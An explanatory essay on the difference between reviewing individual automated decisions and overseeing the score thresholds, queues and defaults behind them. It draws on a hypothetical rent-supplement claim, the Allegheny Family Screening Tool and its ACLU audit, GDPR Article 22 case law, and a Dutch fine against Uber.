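# Human review of individual automated decisions compared with oversight of the thresholds and defaults behind them

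## At what levels can people control an automated decision?

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people, or to settle most of a decision before a human sees it. Welfare agencies use it to decide who qualifies for a benefit, courts use it to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant, and child-protection services use it to choose which families to investigate. Much of this software produces a numerical score that estimates how likely something is, and the organisation treats people differently depending on their score.

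People can control automated decisions at two levels. An official can review one case and change its outcome, or officials, managers and legislators can govern the rules that apply to every case, such as the score threshold, which files go to a person first, and what happens when nobody acts. People debating "human oversight" often fail to distinguish these levels, although each requires different people, powers and information. An invented benefit claim shows how each level works.

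### One claim from start to finish

In a hypothetical example, Dana Holt works part-time in a bakery and applies for a rent supplement. Her city's benefits agency receives 10,000 such claims a month.

The first step is gathering data. Holt enters her income and rent on a form, and the agency's software compares them with a payroll register. In March the bakery paid her two months of back wages in one sum, and the software counts that sum as her normal monthly pay. The agency's data staff chose the register, the bakery supplied the figure, and a contractor wrote the line of code that treats any month's pay as typical.

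A model uses this comparison and a few other fields to calculate a score from 0 to 100 for the risk that the claim is wrong, through error or fraud. Holt's score is 74. An outside vendor built the model from old claims that agency staff had labelled correct or incorrect. The score is only a prediction. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, which is useful here because different people control these four steps.

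The agency's head of fraud control turned the prediction into a recommendation by setting a threshold of 70. A threshold is the score at which a system treats a case differently. The agency pays claims that score below 70, about which there are 9,200 a month, without reviewing them. At 70 or above, the software flags the claim, holds the money and recommends refusal. Holt qualifies for the supplement, so her claim was wrongly flagged, which is called a false positive. The agency would have paid her if the threshold had been 75. A claimant who hid a second job and scored 55 gets the money, which is called a false negative, or missed case.

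The 800 flagged claims go into a queue, which determines which cases a person sees, in what order and for how long. An operations manager sorted it by score, highest first, and allowed 20 minutes a file. Two reviewers, each with 100 hours a month for this work, get through 600 files, including Holt's at number 570.

The queue also has a default, the outcome that takes effect unless someone acts to change it. The city council approved a regulation under which a flagged claim lapses after 30 days and a refusal letter goes out. Nobody reads the last 200 claims in the queue, so they all lapse. Holt's claim avoided this by 30 places. If the regulation released the money after 30 days instead, the same 200 people would be paid, even with the model, threshold and staff unchanged.

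On day 28 a reviewer opens Holt's file. The screen shows the score, the recommendation and a note that Holt's declared income is below her recorded income. The reviewer may confirm the refusal or override it, which means deciding to depart from the system's recommendation or default. She cannot see the payroll entries by date and has no time to ring the bakery, so she confirms the refusal.

Holt appeals to an independent tribunal and brings her payslips. The tribunal orders the agency to pay, and the money arrives four months late. The contractor's line of code doesn't change, so the next claimant who receives a lump sum in one month will get much the same score.

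### What each level can change

Individual review means that a person examines one case and may confirm or change its outcome. The reviewer and the tribunal both did this. System-level oversight means that people examine, approve and revise the rules that shape all cases, including thresholds, queues and defaults. An override would have paid Holt and left the other 799 flagged claims unchanged. Two system-level changes would also have helped her, and neither would have required anyone to know about her. Repairing the back-pay rule would have helped everyone in her position, including people who never complain. Raising the threshold to 75 would have helped her too, but it would have meant paying some claims that really are wrong.

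People can read individual decisions as a way to oversee the whole system. In *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman discuss complaints against automated content moderation on online platforms, where YouTube alone removed 1.16 billion comments in three months. They propose that policy experts read statistically representative samples of decisions and use the findings to fix the moderation system. They would generally keep individual review, through an appeal to a person, for users who could lose a whole account.

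Other tools for system-level oversight rely on documents or data. An impact assessment examines and documents a system's likely effects, usually before anyone uses it. In an audit, the operator or an outsider checks the system against stated criteria. Revalidation retests whether the system and its thresholds still perform as claimed on current cases.

Engineers and lawyers have terms for these positions. A person "in the loop" takes part in a particular decision, as Holt's reviewer did. A person "on the loop" watches the system run and can step in. A person "over the loop" sets and revises the rules for the whole process, though this term is the least settled of the three, and some writers use it for monitoring alone.

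Even "in the loop" is ambiguous. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) define it as involvement in a single, particular decision, which includes some people whom others place "on" the loop. They do not require the person to be good at the task or able to affect it much, because laws often put people in loops without ensuring either. They also call their own definition misleading. Whether a lift has a human in the loop, for example, depends on how its task is defined. If the task is to move between floors on request, no human is in the loop, since lift operators are gone. If the task includes choosing the floor, the passenger is in the loop every time. The narrow definition excludes the contractor, the vendor and the operations manager in Holt's case, who between them settled most of what happened to her.

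Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, makes the same distinction. He uses "human oversight" only for human judgment at the moment when an algorithm produces a specific prediction or decision, and treats people's councils and public task forces as something separate. He argues that human oversight in this sense mainly lends legitimacy to flawed tools, which is one side of a long dispute that predates the software.

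### Where the contrast comes from

In 1970 the US Supreme Court held, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments. The Court expected decisions to be more accurate if each claimant had a chance to answer. Jerry Mashaw, an American scholar of administrative law, argued in "The Management Side of Due Process", a 1974 article in the *Cornell Law Review*, that hearings held on request cannot secure accuracy, fairness and timeliness across large numbers of welfare claims. He concluded that fair process also depends on how an agency manages the quality of all its decisions.

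The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, had taken up the same theme a year earlier. Its *Quality Assurance Systems in the Adjudication of Claims of Entitlement to Benefits* (1973) called for "positive caseload management", in which an agency would develop standards and methods for measuring the accuracy, timeliness and fairness of its decisions, then evaluate those decisions continuously. This approach does not depend on computers, since a threshold can also be a line in a clerk's manual.

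*Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the political scientist Michael Lipsky, is about the officials who deal with the public directly, such as welfare workers and police officers. Because rules never fit every case and there is never enough time, these officials develop routines and shortcuts. Lipsky argued that their decisions, added up, "effectively become the public policies they carry out", whatever the legislature wrote. The officials also face a constant conflict between their duty to treat everyone alike by following the rules and their duty to respond to each person's situation by departing from them.

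*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) asks what happens when officials no longer decide individual cases. It traces the history of the office that awarded student grants in the Netherlands. In the early days, officials knew many applicants and had wide discretion. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and they gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

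Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, which left the officials less discretion. By the early 1980s they were mostly pressing a button to accept the computer's proposal. Under a 1986 law, staff typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person assessed an application only if the student lodged a formal objection. A reorganisation around 1996 began to remove the typists too.

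Bovens and Zouridis call the three stages street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracy. In system-level bureaucracy, discretion has moved to system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts, who must decide what a vague word in a statute will mean in code. The grant system, for example, contained one reading of the rules on travel expenses, which an administrative court rejected. The case also shows that the two levels are connected, because a court can review the rule in the system as well as the outcome of a decision.

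One gain they see in automation is that a computer does not treat people differently because an official saw them arrive by car. They also warn of rigidity, which their second case illustrates. Before 1990, a Dutch prosecutor could reduce a speeding fine if the driver proved that a traffic sign had been missing. Under the automated system that followed, the fine was fixed whatever the circumstances. They propose remedies for both the system and individual decisions. For the system, parliament should be able to check how agencies translate law into software, and agencies should publish their decision trees. For individual decisions, citizens should have hardship clauses to rely on, and an agency might guarantee that a member of staff will assess a person's situation on request.

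The half-automated middle stage may be the worst of the three. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, who found most errors where an expert system gave officials incomplete support and the officials relied on it too heavily. Such over-reliance is usually called automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output despite available evidence that it is wrong.

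Bovens and Zouridis base their claim on only two Dutch agencies and limit it to large offices that process routine cases under detailed law. They leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. The systems they studied applied if-then rules taken from statutes, whereas a score like Holt's also requires someone to choose the number at which the agency stops paying, which the law doesn't have to set. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) later extended the system-level label to organisations that use data science to direct their resources and interventions.

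### What the people are there to do

Whether a decision needs a person at one level or the other depends on what the person is for. Crootof and colleagues complain that lawmakers seldom say. They list nine roles, which can overlap:

- Corrective: the person improves the result, by catching a plain error, by fitting a general rule to unusual circumstances, or by countering a bias. A doctor who knows that a patient refuses blood transfusions would adjust a risk estimate that takes transfusions for granted.
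- Resilience: the person takes over, or stops everything, when the system breaks down, as a pilot should when the autopilot fails.
- Justificatory: the person gives reasons, so that whoever is affected can accept the decision or contest it.
- Dignitary: the person's involvement keeps the system from treating someone as a mere object. On the strong version human attention is respectful in itself; on the weaker one it matters because it brings in context and lets the affected person answer back.
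- Accountability: there is someone to hold liable or to blame.
- Stand-in: the person's presence is a token that somebody has done something about the risks of automation, whether or not any work gets done.
- Friction: the person slows things down, as a rule requiring human approval of each high-frequency trade would.
- "Warm body": the arrangement preserves a job.
- Interface: the person helps others use the system, like a clerk who enters a customer's answers and explains the result.

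These roles require different powers and information. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who gives honest reasons for it only needs to understand how the software reached it. Someone who absorbs blame only has to be present, and Crootof and colleagues borrow the term "liability sponge" for such a person. Holt's reviewer could change the result but lacked the payroll dates that would have shown her that a correction was needed. She could still be blamed if a newspaper took up the case, because she signed the refusal.

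Their example of a missing corrector is MIDAS, Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud, which accused people and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93 percent of its fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44 percent in cases a person had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap is only a rough indication of the reviewers' effect. In settling a lawsuit, Michigan agreed that a person would take part in every fraud determination, which placed human control at the level of the single case.

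Some of the nine roles suit individual review, some suit oversight of thresholds and defaults, and others can be filled at either level. Fitting a rule to unusual circumstances belongs to individual review almost by definition, since somebody has to know the circumstances. So do most of the dignitary and interface roles. Holt could show her payslips to a tribunal, but she had no such opportunity when the threshold was set. Bias is easier to detect when overseeing the whole system. A reviewer with one file open cannot tell whether the system flags part-time workers twice as often as everyone else, while an analyst with a year of outcomes can. Plain errors can be corrected one at a time through individual review or by the hundred through changes to the system. Accountability can rest with the reviewer who confirmed the refusal or with the head of fraud control who set the threshold at 70. Friction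 can mean a pause before each decision or slower adoption of the whole system.

Some of these aims also conflict with accuracy. Crootof and colleagues give the example of criminal sentencing. Even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better than a judge, which they regard as an immense "if", the value of having a human pass sentence and explain it might still be a reason to keep the judge central to the decision.

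## What does a threshold settle before a reviewer opens a file?

Dana Holt waited four months for her rent supplement because her claim scored 74 and the head of fraud control had set the threshold at 70. An official can base a threshold on the harm each kind of error does or on the number of files staff can read, and these two methods often give different results. Either way, the threshold largely determines how many people the agency will wrongly flag and how many cases it will miss.

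### A threshold based on costs

Suppose a model estimates the probability p that a claim is wrong. If the agency flags the claim, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, and each wrongful flag has a cost, C_FP (for "false positive"). If the agency leaves the claim alone, it makes a mistake with probability p, and each missed case has a cost, C_FN (for "false negative"). On average, flagging costs less when

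(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold is the harm of a wrongful flag divided by the combined harm of a wrongful flag and a missed case. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) derives this rule and credits it to the computer scientist Charles Elkan. If a missed case is four times as bad as a wrongful flag, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.20. If it is ten times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 10), or about 0.09. Equal harms give 0.5, so software that picks the likelier answer treats both errors as equally bad. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) explains that the standard way of counting errors in machine learning makes the same assumption.

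An agency that sets a low threshold accepts many wrongful flags. Among claims scoring just above 0.20, about four in five are in order, and the agency flags them all to catch the one in five that is not.

The formula doesn't settle whose costs to count. An agency loses money when it misses a case, while a claimant like Holt bears most of the cost of a wrongful flag. If the agency counts only its own losses, C_FP and the threshold are both close to zero, and almost everyone gets flagged. The cost of a wrongful flag also depends on what happens next. A flag that leads to a phone call does little harm, but in Holt's agency the default turned an unread flag into a refusal. Changing the default also changes C_FP, so anyone who does so should review the threshold. Costs also differ from person to person, since a refused claimant with savings can wait for an appeal more easily than one without,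 so in principle each case could have its own threshold.

The rule also needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 20 percent of the claims the model scores at 0.20 really are wrong. Scores that only rank cases aren't enough, according to *To do or not to do* (2021). Holt's 74 might mean only that the claim is riskier than one scoring 73. If only 30 percent of claims scoring around 70 turn out to be wrong, an official who reads a threshold of 70 as "70 percent" will think the agency treats a wrongful refusal as more than twice as bad as a missed case, when it does the reverse. An agency without calibrated probabilities can instead test many thresholds on past cases whose outcomes it knows, add up the harm from the errors at each one, and pick the threshold with the least harm. This method depends on accurate records of those outcomes.

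### A threshold based on capacity

Many organisations can't act on every case the cost rule would flag. A hospital has a fixed number of intensive-care beds, and a benefits agency has a fixed number of reviewers. They can raise the threshold until it flags only as many cases as they can handle. *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) uses a threshold in this way to build a resource limit into cost-sensitive learning.

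Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, combine the two methods. They first find the threshold they would prefer with unlimited resources by weighting the rate of missed cases, the rate of wrongful flags, and the gap between demographic groups in the share of true cases caught. They then find the threshold at which the flags just fill the available capacity, and use the higher of the two. In tests on three datasets with many combinations of weights and capacity limits, capacity determined the threshold in over 80 percent of the combinations. When only a quarter of cases could be acted on, the method missed between 30 and 59 percent of true cases.

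The 80 percent figure depends on the limits that Singh and colleagues chose to test, so it isn't an estimate of how often real agencies are in this position. But it suggests that a long debate about the right weights may change very little if nobody also discusses staffing.

A threshold set by capacity still implies a relative weight for each type of error, even though nobody chose it. Under the cost rule, a threshold of t means that a missed case counts (1 − t)/t times as much as a wrongful flag. If an agency believes that missed cases are four times as bad as wrongful flags, its threshold should be 0.20. If a staff shortage pushes the threshold up to 0.50, the agency is acting as though the two errors were equally bad.

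Weights can mislead in a similar way. Singh and colleagues weight the rates of the two errors rather than individual errors. Among 10,000 cases of which 500 are wrong, one missed case changes its rate by 1 in 500 and one wrongful flag changes its rate by 1 in 9,500. Equal weights on the rates therefore give a missed case 19 times the weight of a wrongful flag. Leaving aside the gap between groups, an official who picked equal weights to be even-handed would get a threshold of 0.05.

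Under Singh and colleagues' rule, Holt's agency would have raised its threshold to flag only the 600 claims its reviewers could read, and would have paid the 200 its default refused. Holt ranked 570th and would still have been flagged.

### What review can repair in 10,000 cases

A hypothetical agency has 10,000 cases, of which a perfect system would flag 500. It is choosing between two thresholds. The lower one flags 1,000 cases, 350 correctly and 650 incorrectly, and misses 150. The higher one flags 500, 250 correctly and 250 incorrectly, and misses 250. Reviewers read every flagged file. They clear 20 percent of the incorrect flags and mistakenly clear 4 percent of the correct ones.

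The last three columns below give a weighted total of all errors, counting a wrongful flag as 1 and a missed case as 2, 4 or 10. The totals leave out the reviewers' wages.

| | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Cost at 1:2 | Cost at 1:4 | Cost at 1:10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold, no review | 350 | 650 | 150 | 950 | 1,250 | 2,150 |
| Lower threshold, with review | 336 | 520 | 164 | 848 | 1,176 | 2,160 |
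| Higher threshold, no review | 250 | 250 | 250 | 750 | 1,250 | 2,750 |
| Higher threshold, with review | 240 | 200 | 260 | 720 | 1,240 | 2,800 |

At the lower threshold, the reviewers clear 130 wrongful flags. Raising the threshold prevents 400 wrongful flags without anyone reading a file. To match that, reviewers would have to clear 62 percent of the wrongful flags at the lower threshold, about three times as many as they do now.

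However, reviewers remove about nine wrongful flags for every extra missed case (130 against 14), while raising the threshold removes only four (400 against 100). This makes sense because a reviewer can look at the file, while the threshold uses only the score. An agency that cares a lot about missed cases has a good reason to keep the lower threshold and pay for review.

Which threshold is better depends on the cost of a wrong flag relative to a missed case, even though the reviewers do the same work in all three columns. The two thresholds differ over 500 cases, of which 100, or 20 percent, deserve a flag. The cost rule also gives a threshold of 20 percent for a ratio of 1:4, so without review the two options tie at 1,250. Review then makes the lower threshold better. At 1:2 the higher threshold is better. At 1:10 the lower threshold is better, but review makes the result slightly worse,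 because the 14 mistaken clearances cost 140 and the 130 correct ones save only 130.

Review can also justify a lower threshold, since some wrongful flags will no longer do their full harm. If reviewers clear a share r of wrongful flags and a share e of right ones, the cost rule becomes

p > (1 − r) × C_FP / [(1 − r) × C_FP + (1 − e) × C_FN]

The reviewers in this example clear one wrongful flag in five. At a ratio of 1:4, that justifies only a small reduction in the threshold, from 0.20 to about 0.17, although designers sometimes defend a low threshold on the grounds that a person will check every flag.

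At the lower threshold, nobody reads the 9,000 unflagged files, which contain the 150 missed cases, about one in every 60. Even perfect reviewers, who would clear all 650 wrongful flags, would never see those cases, and the agency wouldn't learn of them unless it sampled unflagged files or somebody complained. Any correct flags that real reviewers cleared by mistake would add to the number of missed cases.

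### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh and has 1.2 million residents, has used a score to help screen reports about children since August 2016. State law requires the county to investigate every report that alleges abuse as the statute defines it. For other reports, which concern matters such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, county staff can choose to investigate ("screen in") or close the report without an investigation ("screen out"). Reports of this second kind made up about 82 percent of the total in the period after the tool arrived, according to *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), a summary by the county's Department of Human Services.

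The Allegheny Family Screening Tool estimates the probability that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years. An earlier version also predicted whether someone would report the child again, but the developers dropped that prediction because repeated calls can come from a custody dispute. To turn the probabilities into scores from 1 to 20, they ranked past records, each of one child in one report, by predicted probability and cut the ranking into 20 equal bands (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*). A child who scores 20 is in the top five percent.

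These scores are ranks, so the cost rule doesn't apply to them directly. A committee choosing between a threshold of 17 and 18 is choosing what share of children to treat as high-risk, which is closer to setting the volume of cases than to weighing the relative harm of two errors.

A report often names several children, and the tool uses the highest score among them. This helps explain why scores of 18 to 20 cover 15 percent of children's records, yet in 2019 the developers put 24 percent of all reports in the high-risk category. If three children's scores were unrelated, there would be a 39 percent chance that at least one reached 18. Siblings' scores are related, so the real figure is lower, but the chance still grows with each additional child.

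The county attaches a "protocol" to high and low scores. Allegheny County DHS (2024) gives a later version of the rules than the developers did in 2019:

| Protocol | Condition in 2019 | Condition in 2024 | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Highest score 18 or above, and a child under 16 | The same | Investigate |
| Low risk | Highest score below 11, and every child 12 or older | Highest score 12 or below, and every child 7 or older | Do not investigate |
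| None | All other reports | All other reports | None; staff decide |

Because of the age conditions, a low score alone doesn't lead to a recommendation to screen out. No protocol applies to a report about a three-year-old with a score of 2. The county's documents aren't quite consistent about the upper age, and the 2019 report gives both "under age 16" and "16 years or younger" in the same table.

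The high-risk protocol requires an investigation unless a supervisor overrides it and justifies the override in writing. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023) reports that a screener could investigate a low-risk report without a supervisor's approval. These rules make it easier to investigate too much than too little. They have much the same effect as treating a missed case as the worse error when setting the threshold, but they work through the default and leave the threshold unchanged.

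People decide more under Allegheny's threshold than under the one in the 10,000-case example. Screeners handle every report, including those with low scores, and in 2019 they had full discretion over 72 percent of them. Supervisors also override the default. From December 2016 to November 2018, staff followed it for 61 percent of the reports marked for automatic screen-in, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). When a fault produced wrong scores in the first year, staff did not simply follow them. But the protocol determines what staff see. For a high-risk report, the screen shows the label instead of the score, so a screener can't tell an 18 from a 20.

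### The ACLU's audit

The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil-rights organisation, audited the tool on the premise that its technical design choices were policy decisions. For the audit, *The Devil is in the Details*, the county supplied anonymised records of reports from 2010 to 2014 with roughly 800 variables, the weights of several versions of the model, and three months of live data from early 2021. The auditors worked mainly with the version in use in July 2021, recalculating its scores and comparing different ways of presenting the same predictions to a screener.

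In an invented example, a family's children are 5, 10 and 15 years old and have risk scores of 5, 10 and 18. The five-year-old is the alleged victim. A screener could see all three scores, only the alleged victim's 5, or only the household's highest score, 18. Under the county's rules, the screener sees "high risk" because one child scored 18 and at least one is under 16.

When each child had a separate score, Black and non-Black families received most scores at similar rates. The gap widened when the auditors gave each household a single result. Under the county's protocols, the tool labelled 33 percent of Black households high-risk, compared with 20 percent of other households. A household counts as Black here if the county's data record at least one person on the report as Black. Black households scored higher on average than other households of the same size, so household size doesn't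 explain the gap. The model and its predictions stayed the same, so the wider gap came from a decision about how to combine scores.

The auditors also retrained the model without juvenile probation records. They measured its accuracy by the AUC, which here is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen child whom a judge later removed above a randomly chosen child who stayed at home. Without the records, the AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737, but the share of households with such records that the tool labelled high-risk fell by over 10 percent. Probation records appeared in 27 percent of reports on Black households and 9 percent of the others. The auditors also compared people whose data matched except for whether the alleged perpetrator had used the county's behavioural health services. Those with such a record scored up to three points higher, enough to move a family from 15 to the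 threshold of 18.

They also object to the five-percent bands. Earlier research on the tool found that fewer than half of the children with the top score of 20 were removed, but someone who sees that score may think removal is almost certain.

The audit measured labels, not what staff did with them, so the 33 and 20 percent are not rates of investigation. The gap also does not prove that the labels were wrong, since the families may have faced different risks. Data on which children were later removed cannot provide an independent check, because the score affects the county decisions that influence removals. For this reason, the auditors decline to say whether the tool is "fair". They asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none when they published.

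### The county's position

Allegheny County DHS says that before it had its screening tool, staff investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and turned away one in four of the highest-risk ones. It believes the tool has made screening more accurate and reduced racial disparities, while people still make every decision.

According to the Allegheny County DHS summary of an evaluation the county commissioned from Stanford University, investigations became less common among low-risk children and much more common among high-risk ones. The gap in investigation rates between Black and white children shrank by 32 percent, although the county's table doesn't mark this result as statistically significant. The evaluators couldn't fully separate the tool's effects from those of the policy changes around it, and part of their study period fell in the pandemic.

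Rittenhouse and colleagues compared the Black–white gap in investigations before and after August 2016. The overall gap fell by 19 percent. Among reports with the same score, it fell by 2.7 percentage points, or 46 percent. Two of the three authors disclose that they built the tool under contract to the county.

These findings and the ACLU's can both be true, because the ACLU asked how the tool's labels differ between groups, while the county asks whether decisions have become more equal. The 46 percent figure doesn't address the ACLU's findings because comparing families with equal scores takes the scores as given. If probation records push a Black family's score up to 18, the comparison treats that family the same as a white family at 18. Rittenhouse and colleagues accept that gaps between groups with the same score are probably unwarranted only if the tool predicts equally well for both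 groups.

The developers' own checks give some reason to doubt this. Vaithianathan and colleagues compared the scores with hospital records and found that children labelled high-risk had higher odds of a later injury visit, by 89 percent among non-Black children but only 41 percent among Black children. The label was therefore a weaker sign of injury for Black children, who received it more often. The 19 percent fall is less impressive but better evidence for the county, and it doesn't depend on the scores predicting equally well for both groups.

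Allegheny County DHS says supervisors regularly override both of the 2024 defaults. Its current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the tool as still in use and "designed to support, not replace, professional judgment". The page doesn't mention any thresholds, so a parent who reads it won't learn that a score of 18 can make an investigation the default.

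## Which laws require a person to review each decision, and what do they leave open?

Many legislatures have decided to keep a person involved in automated decisions, and Allegheny County likewise describes its tool as a support for professional judgment. Green collected 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms and sorted them by the principle they emphasise. Twenty-three were proposed or passed laws, eight were policy guidance, and ten concerned American risk scores, including Allegheny's.

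| Approach | Documents | Type of document | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | All proposed or passed laws | The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | One law, three pieces of guidance, ten documents on risk scores | A Canadian directive under which a person must make the final decision in high-impact cases |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Two proposed or passed laws, five pieces of guidance | A Washington State law on facial recognition |

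Green counts 19 laws that restrict "solely" automated decisions, although he gives the total as 20 elsewhere. Twelve of the 19 also let people ask for a human to reconsider a decision. Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act uses similar wording for users' complaints to online platforms.

Green argues that restricting only "solely" automated decisions changes little. In courts and child protection, an official usually makes the final decision already, so the restriction has no effect on many of the systems people protest about. Where no official takes part, an organisation can avoid the restriction by adding one who approves whatever the software proposes.

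Documents that emphasise discretion also focus on a person's power to override individual decisions. Allegheny's human services department wrote that the tool does not "dictate" screening decisions, because supervisors have full discretion over them. The department could have written the same sentence with a high-risk threshold of 12 instead of 18, because the sentence does not address the choice of threshold.

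None of the seven documents that require "meaningful" input defines the word precisely, but Green finds three conditions in them. Reviewers must understand how the algorithm works, have the competence and authority to disagree with it, and weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on its output. These conditions are demanding, but they all concern the reviewer, so an agency could meet them without anyone examining why it flags claims at 70.

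### Article 22 of the GDPR

The GDPR has applied since 2018, and its Article 22 is the model for many of the laws in Green's survey. It applies to "profiling", which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, as well as to simpler kinds of automation. A lawyer would work through it in this order:

1. Has someone, or some system, made a decision about a person?
2. Does the decision rest solely on automated processing?
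3. Does it have a legal effect on the person, or a similarly significant one?
4. If all three answers are yes, the decision is unlawful unless it falls under an exception. The exceptions are that the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, that EU or national law authorises it, or that the person has explicitly consented.
5. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards of its own.

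Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

If Dana Holt's city were in the EU, the 200 claims a month that the agency refuses without anyone reading them would be decisions based solely on automated processing. The agency would need an exception, most likely a law that authorises such refusals and protects the claimants. Article 22 therefore restricts defaults, because an organisation needs an exception before it can let a serious refusal take effect automatically.

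It would be easier for the agency to hire a third reviewer to open the last 200 files for a minute each and confirm every refusal. On a literal reading of Article 22, none of the 800 refusals would then be "solely" automated. Claimants would lose the article's safeguards, including the right to obtain human intervention, even though the model, the threshold and the outcomes would not change.

European regulators reject this literal reading. Green quotes their 2018 joint guidance, which says oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". A regulator following it would ask whether the third reviewer had the authority and competence to change a refusal and looked at all the relevant data. This closes part of the loophole, but it requires evidence of what reviewers do, which a regulator usually gets only after somebody complains. Many people don't know they can complain. PPC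 Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) cites a survey in which nearly two in five Dutch residents were unaware of their right to human intervention.

The software also pays 9,200 claims a month without a person reviewing them. Article 22's wording covers any decision with a legal effect, including a favourable one. But a claimant who wrongly receives money has no reason to complain, so the right Article 22 gives claimants is a poor way to find payments made in error.

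### When the score is already the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan and sells the score to lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had calculated her score, but it cited trade secrecy and explained its method only in general terms. SCHUFA argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision about her.

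In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument (case C-634/21). It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party that receives the score from the agency "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court also reasoned that treating only the lender as making a decision would leave a gap, because the applicant would have to ask the lender how the scoring worked, and the lender generally wouldn't know.

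The judgment shifts legal control from the loan officer's decision to the company that builds the score, which now needs one of the exceptions in Article 22. The Court also listed safeguards that a person reviewing a single file could not provide because they concern the whole system, including sound statistical methods and measures to reduce errors and prevent discrimination.

The judgment doesn't settle what score should lead to a refusal. In a typical loan application, the bank sets that threshold and SCHUFA only supplies the score. Whether the score counts as a decision also depends on how much the bank relies on it, so the same score could fall under Article 22 when one bank relies on it strongly and outside it when another treats it as a minor factor. The Court gave no figure for how much reliance is "strong".

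It is also unclear how far the reasoning extends to an organisation that both produces and uses a score, as Holt's agency does. One argument for extending it is that the score can determine the outcome just as strongly. Against that, the Court was worried that a person might not get the information they needed from either of two companies, a problem that can't arise in the same way within one organisation. Even if the reasoning doesn't extend that far, the claimant could still argue that the reviewer's involvement was only token.

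A second judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, February 2025), concerns what the company must explain. A mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. It may be acceptable to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must give it to a regulator or court, which balances the company's interests against the person's.

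Such an explanation could have helped Holt spot the back-pay error immediately, by telling her that her score would have been below 70 with one month's wages in the register instead of two. The explanation depends on the threshold, because a change in the data changes the result only if it moves the score across the threshold. But the right covers only an explanation of her own result. It doesn't give her a say in whether the threshold should be 70, or entitle her to know how many other people the agency wrongly flags.

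### The fine against Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers and for telling them too little about those decisions. Uber is appealing the regulator's decision. The original complaint came from more than 170 drivers in France, but the Dutch authority led the case because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

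According to PPC Land, between 2018 and 2022 software tracked drivers' behaviour and customer ratings, and deactivated an account when it suspected fraud or a rating fell too low. Persistently low ratings led to permanent removal. The French data-protection regulator, CNIL, worked on the case, and its statement *Automated decisions* (2026) reports a finding of "complete absence of human intervention" in these deactivations.

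Uber disputes this. A spokesperson told Reuters that its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber also maintains that a person reviewed every permanent deactivation and that suspensions for suspected fraud were generally brief, according to a post on Kaamel's commercial blog, *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations* (2026). The post adds that the authority had not yet published its full decision, so outsiders could not check the evidence for either account.

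An earlier court case shows that having a reviewer might not have been enough. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that in April 2023 the court ruled for drivers who had sued Uber and found that the company's human reviews were only a symbolic act. In its rulings on Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, the court also treated assigning rides and calculating fraud scores as automated decisions. Assigning rides is close to managing a queue, since the software chooses which driver gets the next job. The court was therefore willing to apply Article 22 to decisions made before anyone considered closing an account.

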